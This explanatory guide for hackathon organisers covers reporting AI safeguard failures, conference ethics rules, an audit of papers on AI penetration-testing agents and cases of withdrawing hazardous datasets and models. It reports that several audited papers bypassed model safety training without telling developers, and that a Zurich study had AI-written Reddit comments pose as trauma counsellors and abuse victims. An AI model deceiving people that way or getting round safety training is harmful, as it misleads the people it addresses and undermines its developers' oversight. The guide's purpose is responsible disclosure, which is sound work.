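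When the tool launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a recipient can either deal with the flaw or coordinate a repair among the affected vendors. There is no evidence yet on whether the tool leads companies to repair flaws faster. A hackathon team can already use it to write one good report, but should download a copy and send it to each company itself.

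Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. But these promises may not cover work the company excludes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use. People who test for jailbreaks may therefore be the least protected.

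The coordination centre is the most ambitious idea and the hardest to set up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that would also judge how severe each jailbreak is, limit how long companies can require researchers to stay silent, pay researchers and publish statistics on repair times. They argue that companies now grade reports against rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have a reason to rate them too low. FAR.AI finds jailbreaks for a living, so it would probably gain from such a system, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. A stronger objection is that thieves would want access to a single store of unrepaired attacks. The body could reduce that risk by deleting the working prompts once companies had them. It would also need companies to agree to take part.

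Professional Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for companies that run programmes to receive reports of safeguard failures.

### What security conferences ask for

Event projects sometimes become conference papers, and Apart's fellowship, for example, aims for this. By then the first version is usually on the event's website, and the conference can't make that version private, even if it rejects the paper. A conference's ethics rules therefore can't replace the organisers' own review.

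Six leading security conferences have ethics rules for 2026 and reserve the right to reject papers that don't follow them. The table is adapted from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026). In it, "If relevant" marks rules that apply only to some papers or only encourage authors to do something.

| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
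|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A section headed "ethics" or similar | Yes | Yes | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| An analysis of who is affected | Yes | No | No | If relevant | No | No |
| A comparison of benefits and harms | Yes | If relevant | Yes | If relevant | Yes | No |
| Steps taken to reduce harm | Yes | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| A discussion of misuse | If relevant | No | No | If relevant | No | No |
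| Details of any ethics board review | If relevant | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | If relevant | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |

Of the six venues, USENIX Security asks the most of authors, who must explain why they decided to go ahead and either describe how they reduced each harm or list the risks that remain. CCS refers authors to USENIX's instructions for details. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance, so authors can be rejected for breaking a rule without knowing exactly what it requires. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse.

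A field's customs may influence whether researchers report flaws more than written rules do. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most set no specific disclosure requirements. In their sample of papers describing problems found in real systems, 16 of 23 security papers mentioned telling those responsible, compared with four of 19 privacy papers.

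The samples are small, and some authors may have disclosed a problem without saying so. Still, the gap suggests that researchers feel obliged to report what they regard as a "vulnerability" and less obliged to report other problems. Koch and colleagues don't conclude that privacy researchers are wrong, since several steps of the security procedure work badly for privacy violations. Many AI flaws are more like privacy violations than software bugs, because there may be no simple patch and the company may regard the behaviour as normal. An author who finds that a model gives biased advice might therefore never think of contacting the developer.

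A team that went through a hazard review at its event has already answered many of USENIX's questions. Its submission form lists who could misuse the work, and the organisers' record gives their reasons for releasing or restricting it. The team should ask for a copy of that record before the event's staff move on to other jobs.

### Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, any reviewer or area chair (who oversees a group of reviewers) can flag a submission for ethics review. A separate committee of ethics reviewers then comments on it, and the authors can reply. The ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

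In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says that ethics review is not meant as a punishment and that rejections on ethical grounds are rare. When the conference rejected papers for gross violations in the past, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects teams from suspicion when a flag proves unfounded, but newcomers seldom see what ethics reviewers asked others to change.

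NeurIPS won't accept research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. It expects authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse to include safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. It also expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Many companies have no such procedure, so an author may have to explain to reviewers what they tried instead.

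NeurIPS also asks for enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can conflict with holding back a hazardous dataset. Authors can explain the omission in the checklist submitted with each paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness about harms and limitations, and normally not to reject a paper because some of the checklist answers are "no".

Several details matter to teams from open events:

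- They can submit work that has already appeared at a workshop that doesn't publish formal proceedings.
- If they studied people and have no ethics board, they can arrange an equivalent informal review, for example by peers. This would be easier to do before the study than afterwards.
- Every author needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Approval of a new profile can take up to two weeks if the author has no institutional email address.

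The latest available counts of flagged papers come from the organisers of the 2023 review. Reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions that year (3.77%), compared with 474 of 10,858 in 2022 (4.37%) (NeurIPS, 2023). The organisers took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be so, but the form had also changed. In 2023, main track reviewers had to name a specific area of concern, which could have discouraged vague flags. In 2022, they had flagged 80 papers without naming one.

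In 2023, reviewers flagged 76 main track papers, about 0.6% of the track's submissions, under "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the category closest to misuse. Flags of all kinds were much more common in the datasets and benchmarks track, at about 11% of submissions. The organisers did not report how many papers were rejected on ethical grounds. A flag rate alone can't show whether reviewers caught the dangerous papers, since a careful committee and a careless one could flag the same share.

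Ethics reviewers are volunteers. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each to review up to five papers. The main review period lasted two weeks and overlapped with another large conference. A volunteer who knows a lot about consent or bias may know little about DNA synthesis.

Publication venues' ethics rules also cover more than misuse. ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for conferences on language technology. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* describes researchers who used a deceptive account to collect private posts from a website, then published them with the usernames. The harm in this example comes from how the researchers behaved, which is the usual focus of ethical review.

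Conferences borrow from one another's ethics codes. ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, drafted its code in February 2026. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) credits the code of another conference, ICLR, which itself drew on earlier codes. Authors can therefore expect broadly similar principles at several venues, though enforcement procedures may differ.

### Preprints and arXiv

Authors often post a paper on arXiv, the main public server for AI preprints, before any conference reviews it. Volunteer moderators check that a submission looks like scholarly work, fits the subject and is in the right category. New authors may also need an endorsement from an established one. ArXiv doesn't peer-review papers, and it isn't known to check routinely for misuse or to open the code repositories that papers link to.

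NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints, so a hazardous method could be public for months before an ethics reviewer reads it. A tool like the one tested on bioRxiv abstracts might flag some of these papers, but it would miss whatever is in the code. Any promise by event teams not to publish during the organisers' review should therefore cover preprints as well as repositories.

### Misuse statements in papers on AI attackers

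Happe and Cito also examined what researchers had been doing about misuse before the 2026 rules. They collected 54 papers, dated 2023 to 2026, that introduce AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The same agents would also work for attacks without permission. They found 35 papers through an academic database and the other 19, which that search missed, by following citations to two early papers. They scored each paper on 11 ethical points.

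| What the paper reported | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to keep the experiment safe | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| At least one concrete step against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Full code released to the public | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts published, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about whether the code was available | 23 | 43% |

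Authors were about four times as likely to mention misuse as to report a concrete step against it, such as withholding code for security reasons, disclosing a flaw, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping software up to date, did not count as a concrete step. Including it raises the share of papers reporting a step from 15% to about a third. Of the 31 papers that recognised possible misuse, 48% reported neither a concrete step nor general advice.

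Most of the precautions were measures such as isolating the network or having a person approve each command. These stop an agent from damaging other people's computers during the experiment, but a criminal who downloads the code can remove them. Nine papers described bypassing a model's safety training, and none said that the authors had told the company that made the model. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers have come to treat bypassing safety training as an ordinary step in building an agent.

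The audit measured what authors wrote, and some may have contacted a company without saying so. In the 23 papers that didn't mention their code, some authors may have withheld it because of the danger. Releasing an agent can also be a reasonable decision, because defenders can use it to test their own systems. Papers whose authors released code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse (70%) than the others (44%). Happe and Cito trace getting round refusals to two early papers, one of which they wrote, so they included their own work in the criticism, although other people might have scored it differently. Happe did the first scoring, discussed difficult cases with Cito, and had two AI models score the papers again as a check.

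The preprints were not clearly worse than the other papers. The 19 papers found through citations discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the 35 from the database. Code or prompts were released with 68% of the papers found through citations and 40% of those from the database. The samples are too small to show that either difference is real.

In the audit, only 37% of the 54 papers had a separate ethics section, which USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require, and only 7% weighed harms against benefits and explained the decision to publish. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit shows how much would have to change but not whether the rules work.

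Happe and Cito expect the rules to improve what authors write more than what they do. At USENIX Security, authors who have done nothing to reduce a risk can comply by listing it as a remaining risk. Happe and Cito recommend asking authors which concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm they accept, and requiring them to report successful jailbreaks to the model's developer. They also want authors to consider how better models might change the danger, since an agent that fails most of its attacks today may succeed with next year's model without any change to its code. Only two of the 54 papers had acknowledged that better models could make misuse worse.

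A fair test of the rules would apply the same scoring to papers submitted after the rules took effect, and compare conferences that have detailed requirements, such as USENIX Security, to those that ask for a sentence or two. If authors at the stricter conferences wrote longer ethics sections but reported no additional concrete steps, Happe and Cito's prediction would be right.

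## Withdrawing a published project and explaining why

Some hazardous projects will get through review. A volunteer may overlook a file, an expert may misjudge one, or a weak attack tool may become effective a year later because the AI model it uses has improved. The organisers then have to deal with a project that others may already have copied, and decide how much to tell the public about it.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

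Organisers can restrict access to an output, delete it, replace it with a redacted version or formally retract it. They can also combine these steps, for example by restricting a repository on the first day and posting a redacted version a week later.

| Action | What a visitor finds afterwards | Can the organisers reverse it? | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A page explaining that access is closed or limited | Yes, within minutes | As a first response, or when other researchers still need the material |
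| Deletion | A notice, or nothing | Only if someone kept a copy | When nobody should hold the material, as with stolen private messages |
| Replacement | The same project without its hazardous part | Yes | When the danger is in a part the team can remove |
| Retraction | The publication, marked as no longer standing | Rarely | When the results are false or the team obtained them improperly |

A retraction corrects the record and usually leaves the work readable, which is right when the problem is that readers might believe it. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had asked arXiv to withdraw a preprint on AI and scientific discovery, posted six months earlier. MIT had reviewed the paper confidentially after people raised concerns about its integrity. It also contacted the economics journal where the author had submitted the paper. Readers needed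 to know that they could not rely on the results, and they could see this from a visible mark against the paper.

Marking a paper as withdrawn does little about a hazardous method, because the danger comes from people reading it. ArXiv normally keeps the earlier versions of a withdrawn paper available, so a team that posts such a method there may be unable to remove it.

If a team replaces a report with an edited version, anyone who has both can compare them and see which parts the organisers thought were dangerous. The team can make the comparison less revealing by rewriting the whole report and leaving out some harmless detail too. As with any redaction, the team should note in the new version that something is missing.

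### The steps

1. Restrict access to the files.
2. Tell the team.
3. List the copies.
4. Ask the people who hold them to remove them.
5. Post a notice.
6. Record what the review missed.

Restricting access comes first because it is easy to reverse. If the concern is mistaken, the team loses a few days of visibility, whereas leaving a hazardous project available during discussion gives more people time to download it. As with holds during the review, one person should be able to close access, and the named group should decide whether to reopen it.

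The organisers will often need the team to close its own repository, and a phone call is the quickest way to ask. A team that agreed at registration that its project could be removed is less likely to object.

Before closing a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, the owner should take a few minutes to save the list of forks (copies made by other users) and the number of downloads. If the owner makes the repository private, its forks stay public, but GitHub cuts their link to the original, so they become harder to find. GitHub shows the owner download counts for only the previous two weeks.

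The team needs to hear what harm the organisers expect and that nobody is accusing it of anything. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) recommends separating blame from responsibility, since someone who did nothing wrong may still be the person best placed to reduce the harm. That is usually true of a hackathon team. Only its members know whether they also sent the files to a friend, put a demo on a personal website or attached the report to a job application, and they are more likely to mention it if they don't feel accused.

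Copies can turn up in several places:

- code hosts, as forks or fresh uploads under another name;
- model hubs, the sites where people share trained models;
- archives, including Software Heritage, which collects public code automatically;
- the event's own belongings, such as recordings of the demonstrations, shared folders and the judges' inboxes;
- derived work, meaning datasets and models that someone else built from the originals.

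Derived work is the hardest to trace, but Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, show how to begin. They traced models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, checked the labels that record which model a newer one was built from, and looked for the names in the code of applications hosted on Hugging Face. An organiser could do the same for one project in about an hour. These searches miss private copies, renamed files and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

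It makes sense to write to the hosting sites before writing to individuals, because a site can remove a file whether or not the person who uploaded it replies. A request to an individual may remind someone of a repository they copied months ago and forgot about, and show them that its makers badly want it back. The message should therefore be dull, with the link, a request to delete the copy and not pass it on, and a contact for questions. If the team used an open-source licence, the person can generally refuse, and someone who has spent weeks building on the files has a good reason to. A safe replacement gives that person something to switch to.

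The record should show which question on the screening form should have revealed the problem, and whether other projects have the same problem. Such a record could have helped the people who maintain large image collections. In 2019 researchers showed that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had slurs as labels on many pictures of people, and its maintainers removed images from those categories. ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, a database of English words. An older collection called Tiny Images also used WordNet, and it stayed online with similar labels until the summer of 2020.

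### Five withdrawals

The best-documented withdrawals in AI come from universities, companies and independent developers. A hackathon that quietly took down an unsafe project would leave little trace, so hackathon organisers have to learn from cases that only partly resemble their own. The table gives the main reason for each withdrawal.

| What was withdrawn | When | Main reason | What its makers or host did |
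|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, photographs of faces | April 2019 | Privacy and consent, with worries about surveillance | Removed it without an announcement |
| DukeMTMC, videos of people on a university campus | April 2019 | Privacy and consent | Removed it without an official explanation |
| Tiny Images, small labelled pictures | June 2020 | Offensive labels and images, and lack of consent | Removed it for good and apologised |
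| GPT-4chan, a language model | June 2022 | Misuse | Blocked access in stages and kept the page |
| LAION-5B, links to pictures with captions | December 2023 | Illegal content | Removed it, then published a cleaned version |

GPT-4chan is the only one of the five cases that was mainly about misuse. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a freely available language model on years of posts from a section of the website 4chan known for racist abuse. He let bots running the model post thousands of messages there before revealing what he had done, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company at first left the model up but stopped visitors from trying it in a browser. It later blocked access completely and left a notice that the model was unavailable. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

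By turning off the browser feature, Hugging Face stopped casual visitors who wanted to see what the model would write. Blocking downloads stopped people who could run a model but not train one. Neither measure would stop someone with the skill to repeat the training, since the original model and a collection of 4chan posts were both public. The marginal risk of leaving GPT-4chan online therefore came from people without that skill, whom a late block could still affect. The case is a useful example for event organisers because the host could act without the author's agreement.

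MS-Celeb-1M is the clearest example of a quiet removal. Microsoft published it in 2016 and described it as the largest public collection for training facial recognition. It held more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, who had not consented to being included. Its users included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. The dataset was public until April 2019, and Roberts (2019) reported its removal two months later in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*. When a journalist asked why it was gone, Microsoft said "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues point out that the end of a challenge isn't a common reason for removing a dataset, and that the removal came only days after the second of two critical reports.

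The makers of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among its labels. It contained about 80 million images, each 32 pixels square, collected by automatically searching the web for pictures matching WordNet's nouns. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images under a single racist term. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits Birhane's study with causing the withdrawal, though the makers acted only after a news site, The Register, had contacted MIT.

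Their statement, most of which appears in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), explained why they had not tried to clean the collection. Many of the pictures were too small for people to recognise, so even checking by hand could not guarantee that nothing offensive remained. Checking each picture for one second would also have taken more than 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. They apologised, said the dataset would not come back and asked everyone to delete their copies.

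CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in wide use after Tiny Images was withdrawn. Other researchers had selected these two small collections from Tiny Images and labelled them by hand. Because they have their own labels, the withdrawal did not automatically apply to them. Organisers who list work derived from a withdrawn project should check whether each item contains the hazardous part.

LAION-5B, a dataset published by the German non-profit LAION, listed more than five billion links to online pictures with their captions. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, about a thousand of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION took the dataset down. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B,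 a version with 2,236 links removed. LAION could identify these links because child protection organisations already held lists it could check the data against.

Those lists contain digital fingerprints of known material, which let LAION find matches without storing or publishing the pictures. Similarly, if a team at an event has to withdraw a file of dangerous sequences, the organisers could give a code host the file's fingerprint so that the host can recognise exact copies without anyone sending the file again. Fingerprinting fails if someone changes a single character, and it can't find a hazard that nobody has listed. Cleaning the links did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old dataset.

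### Whether people stop using withdrawn work

Peng and colleagues studied 946 papers citing three datasets of faces or people, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. For each of these two, they read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or a derivative of it. The table shows what they found after the removals.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public sites | No copies found |
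| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, within the sample | 54 | 73 |
| The dataset's old web page | Filler text | An error message |

If the sample is representative, total uses in 2020 would be about five times as high, or roughly 270 for MS-Celeb-1M and 365 for DukeMTMC. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not find every derived dataset. Many users were well-regarded scientists. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after it went offline, many at the field's most prestigious conferences.

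Researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, even though the original DukeMTMC was no longer available. They mostly used derived versions, especially one made of images of individuals cropped from the videos, for software that recognises the same person on different cameras. That version had long been much more popular than the original. Organisers who have time to pursue only a few copies should start with the ones people use, which may not be the team's own files.

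The study can't show how much the removals reduced use of the data, because nobody knows how many researchers would have used it otherwise. Some papers published in 2020 must have relied on experiments finished before April 2019. But the results show that removing the original was not enough to stop people using the data.

According to Peng and colleagues, a retraction can reduce harm by making data unavailable or by making clear that people should stop using it. Neither dataset's creators made that clear. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in June 2019 for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, but not through any official channel, so someone who found a dead link could assume that a server had failed. Without an official announcement, conferences couldn't easily enforce a withdrawal either.

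Taking down the web pages also removed the licences. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the dataset. The researchers found 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 18 of them had released the models under licences that allowed commercial use. Some of those developers may have ignored the original terms, but after April 2019 newcomers could no longer read them on Microsoft's site. Organisers should keep a project's licence and documentation online when they take down its files.

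The researchers who kept using the face datasets were mostly not trying to hurt anyone, and many might have stopped if someone had asked them clearly. A person who wants to misuse a hazardous project will ignore such a request, so only making the project unavailable can stop them. Clear requests still help, because malicious users often get their copies from honest people who have left them online.

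Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when the host leaves a file in place and adds a warning. They began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the scanner had identified as unsafe, for example because opening the file could run hidden code on the user's computer. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) named in the code of a total of 5,040 public projects. Developers had built 419 further models from 136 of the flagged ones, and people had downloaded those 419 nearly 23,000 times.

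One flagged model, which sorts text by emotional tone, had spread to 449 projects and 82 public online applications, and developers had made 24 new models from it. Only four of those 24 had switched to a safer file format.

These figures overstate the danger in some respects. A name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and the model named most often was a test file for checking software. Some references may also be older than the warning. The study doesn't measure misuse, because the flaws were security problems for the models' own users, who had reason to avoid them. But organisers can hardly expect people to act on a warning that protects strangers if developers don't act on one that protects their own computers.

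Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning when a program tries to download the model, because many developers never visit the model's page. An event can do a simple version of this by keeping the repository's address, removing the files and putting the notice in the file that opens first. A program that tries to fetch the old files will then fail, and its owner will go to the page to find out why.

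Removing a project achieves much more if organisers do it quickly. Suppose people download a project 20 times on its first day and five times on each later day, and each downloader has a 1% chance of posting a copy elsewhere. If the organisers close access after three days, people have downloaded 30 copies, and there is a 26% chance that at least one has been posted publicly. After 30 days, there are 165 copies and an 81% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why organisers should pay particular attention to a project in the days after they publish it, when mentors and judges still remember what was in it.

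### What to put in the notice

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021), by Luccioni and colleagues, sets out in six parts what dataset makers should publish when they withdraw a dataset. The table applies these parts to an invented hackathon project, a program that writes and sends fraudulent emails.

| Part | What to explain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the makers are withdrawing it and who might be harmed | People could use the code for fraud |
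| Plan | How they will carry out the withdrawal and reduce its side effects | The code goes, the report stays, and users can switch to a version that only detects such emails |
| Appeals | How someone can object | An address, and a person who took no part in the decision |
| Timeline | When each step takes effect | Access closed on 4 May, and a review on 4 November |
| Afterwards | What happens to the remaining copy and who may see it | The organisers hold one copy for researchers who pass a check |
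| Publication checks | How conferences and journals can tell that authors should not use it | A permanent label on the project's page |

A short notice can cover nearly all of this. One for the example might read:

"On 4 May we closed access to this project's code because people could use it to cause harm. The report is still available. Please delete any copies of the code and do not share them. The team followed our rules and supports this decision. To request access for research, or to object, write to the address below. We will review the decision on 4 November."

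A withdrawal notice should tell readers what to do and whom to contact, but almost nothing about what the code does. Luccioni and colleagues allow developers to give less detail when a full explanation could add to the harm. An attacker who read "We removed the script that gets past the Acme filter, version 3" would learn the target, the version and that the script works. The notice should also leave out file names, links to copies and quotations from the withdrawn part.

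A withdrawal notice shouldn't be so vague that readers misunderstand it. If it said only that the project was "no longer available", a researcher with a copy would have no reason to stop using it, just as the users of MS-Celeb-1M had none. The request to delete copies and not share them should be in plain words near the top, because it is the part that changes what honest people do. The notice should also include a sentence about the team, because employers will search for the members' names and a bare removal notice looks like a punishment.

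Peng and colleagues recommend making a withdrawal visible wherever the work or anything derived from it remains available, and having conferences require authors to check whether the datasets they use have been withdrawn. Both are difficult if nobody can tell which dataset a paper used. None of the 38 datasets whose management they examined had a permanent identifier, and they couldn't identify the dataset in 42 of 446 citations. An event can avoid this by giving every project a permanent number on publication and including it in any withdrawal notice, so that readers can find the notice by searching for the number.

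The framework's advice to keep a restricted copy addresses a fair objection to withdrawal. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, argue that researchers need to be able to study a dataset after its removal if it has shaped systems people use every day. Defenders may also need to study a withdrawn attack tool to recognise its output. However, someone must guard the copy for years, and keeping some material, such as images of child abuse, would generally be illegal.

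### Quiet or public removal

A withdrawal notice can create an attention hazard by telling people which project to look for. The best-known example from the AI safety community began on the forum LessWrong, where a user called Roko posted an argument that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. On this argument, just reading about the idea could put a person in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied angrily, deleted the post in July 2010 and banned discussion of it for about five years.

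He later said that he had not believed the argument, but saw no benefit in spreading it in case some version of it was sound. The ban made a much more interesting story for outsiders than the post had. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk" and reached newspapers, online encyclopaedias and many people who had never heard of LessWrong.

Removal was especially likely to fail in this case for two reasons. The supposed hazard was an idea that anyone who had read the post could repeat in a sentence, so they still had it after the text was deleted. The forum's founder had also reacted publicly and strongly, which suggested that the idea was worth reading. Removing a program without fuss is different, because people who remember the program still can't run it. This case is also, like *Spycatcher*, a famous failure, and successful removals tend to go unnoticed.

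Deciding not to publish can fail in a similar way if the main finding is already public. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly tested AI on the forum's members. The researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over about four months. Some were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding.

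The university at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Reddit then said it was considering legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. By then, a draft had circulated claiming that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as comments written by people.

The harm in this case happened during the research, so withholding the paper couldn't undo it. Still, the moderators had asked the researchers not to publish, and publication would have rewarded them for deceiving people. But withholding the paper also left journalists and other researchers repeating a striking number without the data to check it, and anyone planning a deceptive campaign had already learned the encouraging result. If organisers face a similar choice after a result has leaked, they could let an independent reviewer read the data and publish a short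 judgement of whether the result holds. This would correct the record without giving the team a publication.

No study compares quiet removals of public projects with announced ones. Peng and colleagues examined two datasets whose makers had given no clear explanation. They did not measure what happened to Tiny Images. The case for a quiet removal is strongest when hardly anyone has seen the material. If a team uploaded a dangerous file last night and nobody has downloaded it, a notice would mostly alert people who would otherwise never have known about it. The organisers can remove the file, tell the team and include the removal in their yearly totals.

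Withdrawing a project without explanation does more harm once other people hold copies, because nobody asks them to stop sharing. A public notice can ask them, but it also prompts other people to look for a copy. Suppose 50 people have a copy. A notice persuades 30 of them to delete it but leads 500 readers to look for one, and 2% of those readers succeed. The number of holders falls from 50 to 30, but ten of them are new holders who sought out something they knew to be dangerous, and they may be more worrying than the people who deleted theirs. Writing privately to known holders avoids most of this risk, so organisers should do that first and save the public notice for projects that people have cited, built on or copied too widely to trace.

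Sometimes people are at risk until they learn of the problem, for example when a published tool attacks a product they use. Organisers should then follow the steps for coordinated disclosure and delay the public notice until a fix is available. When the hazard is a general idea that many people have already read, the best course may be to leave the report up and stop promoting it.

Organisers who remove a project quietly should still answer truthfully if anyone asks why. Microsoft's answer in 2019 satisfied few people and became the most prominent detail in a story about secrecy. Organisers can say, "We took it down because people could misuse it, and we would rather not describe how." That reveals hardly more than the missing page does, and they will have nothing to retract later.
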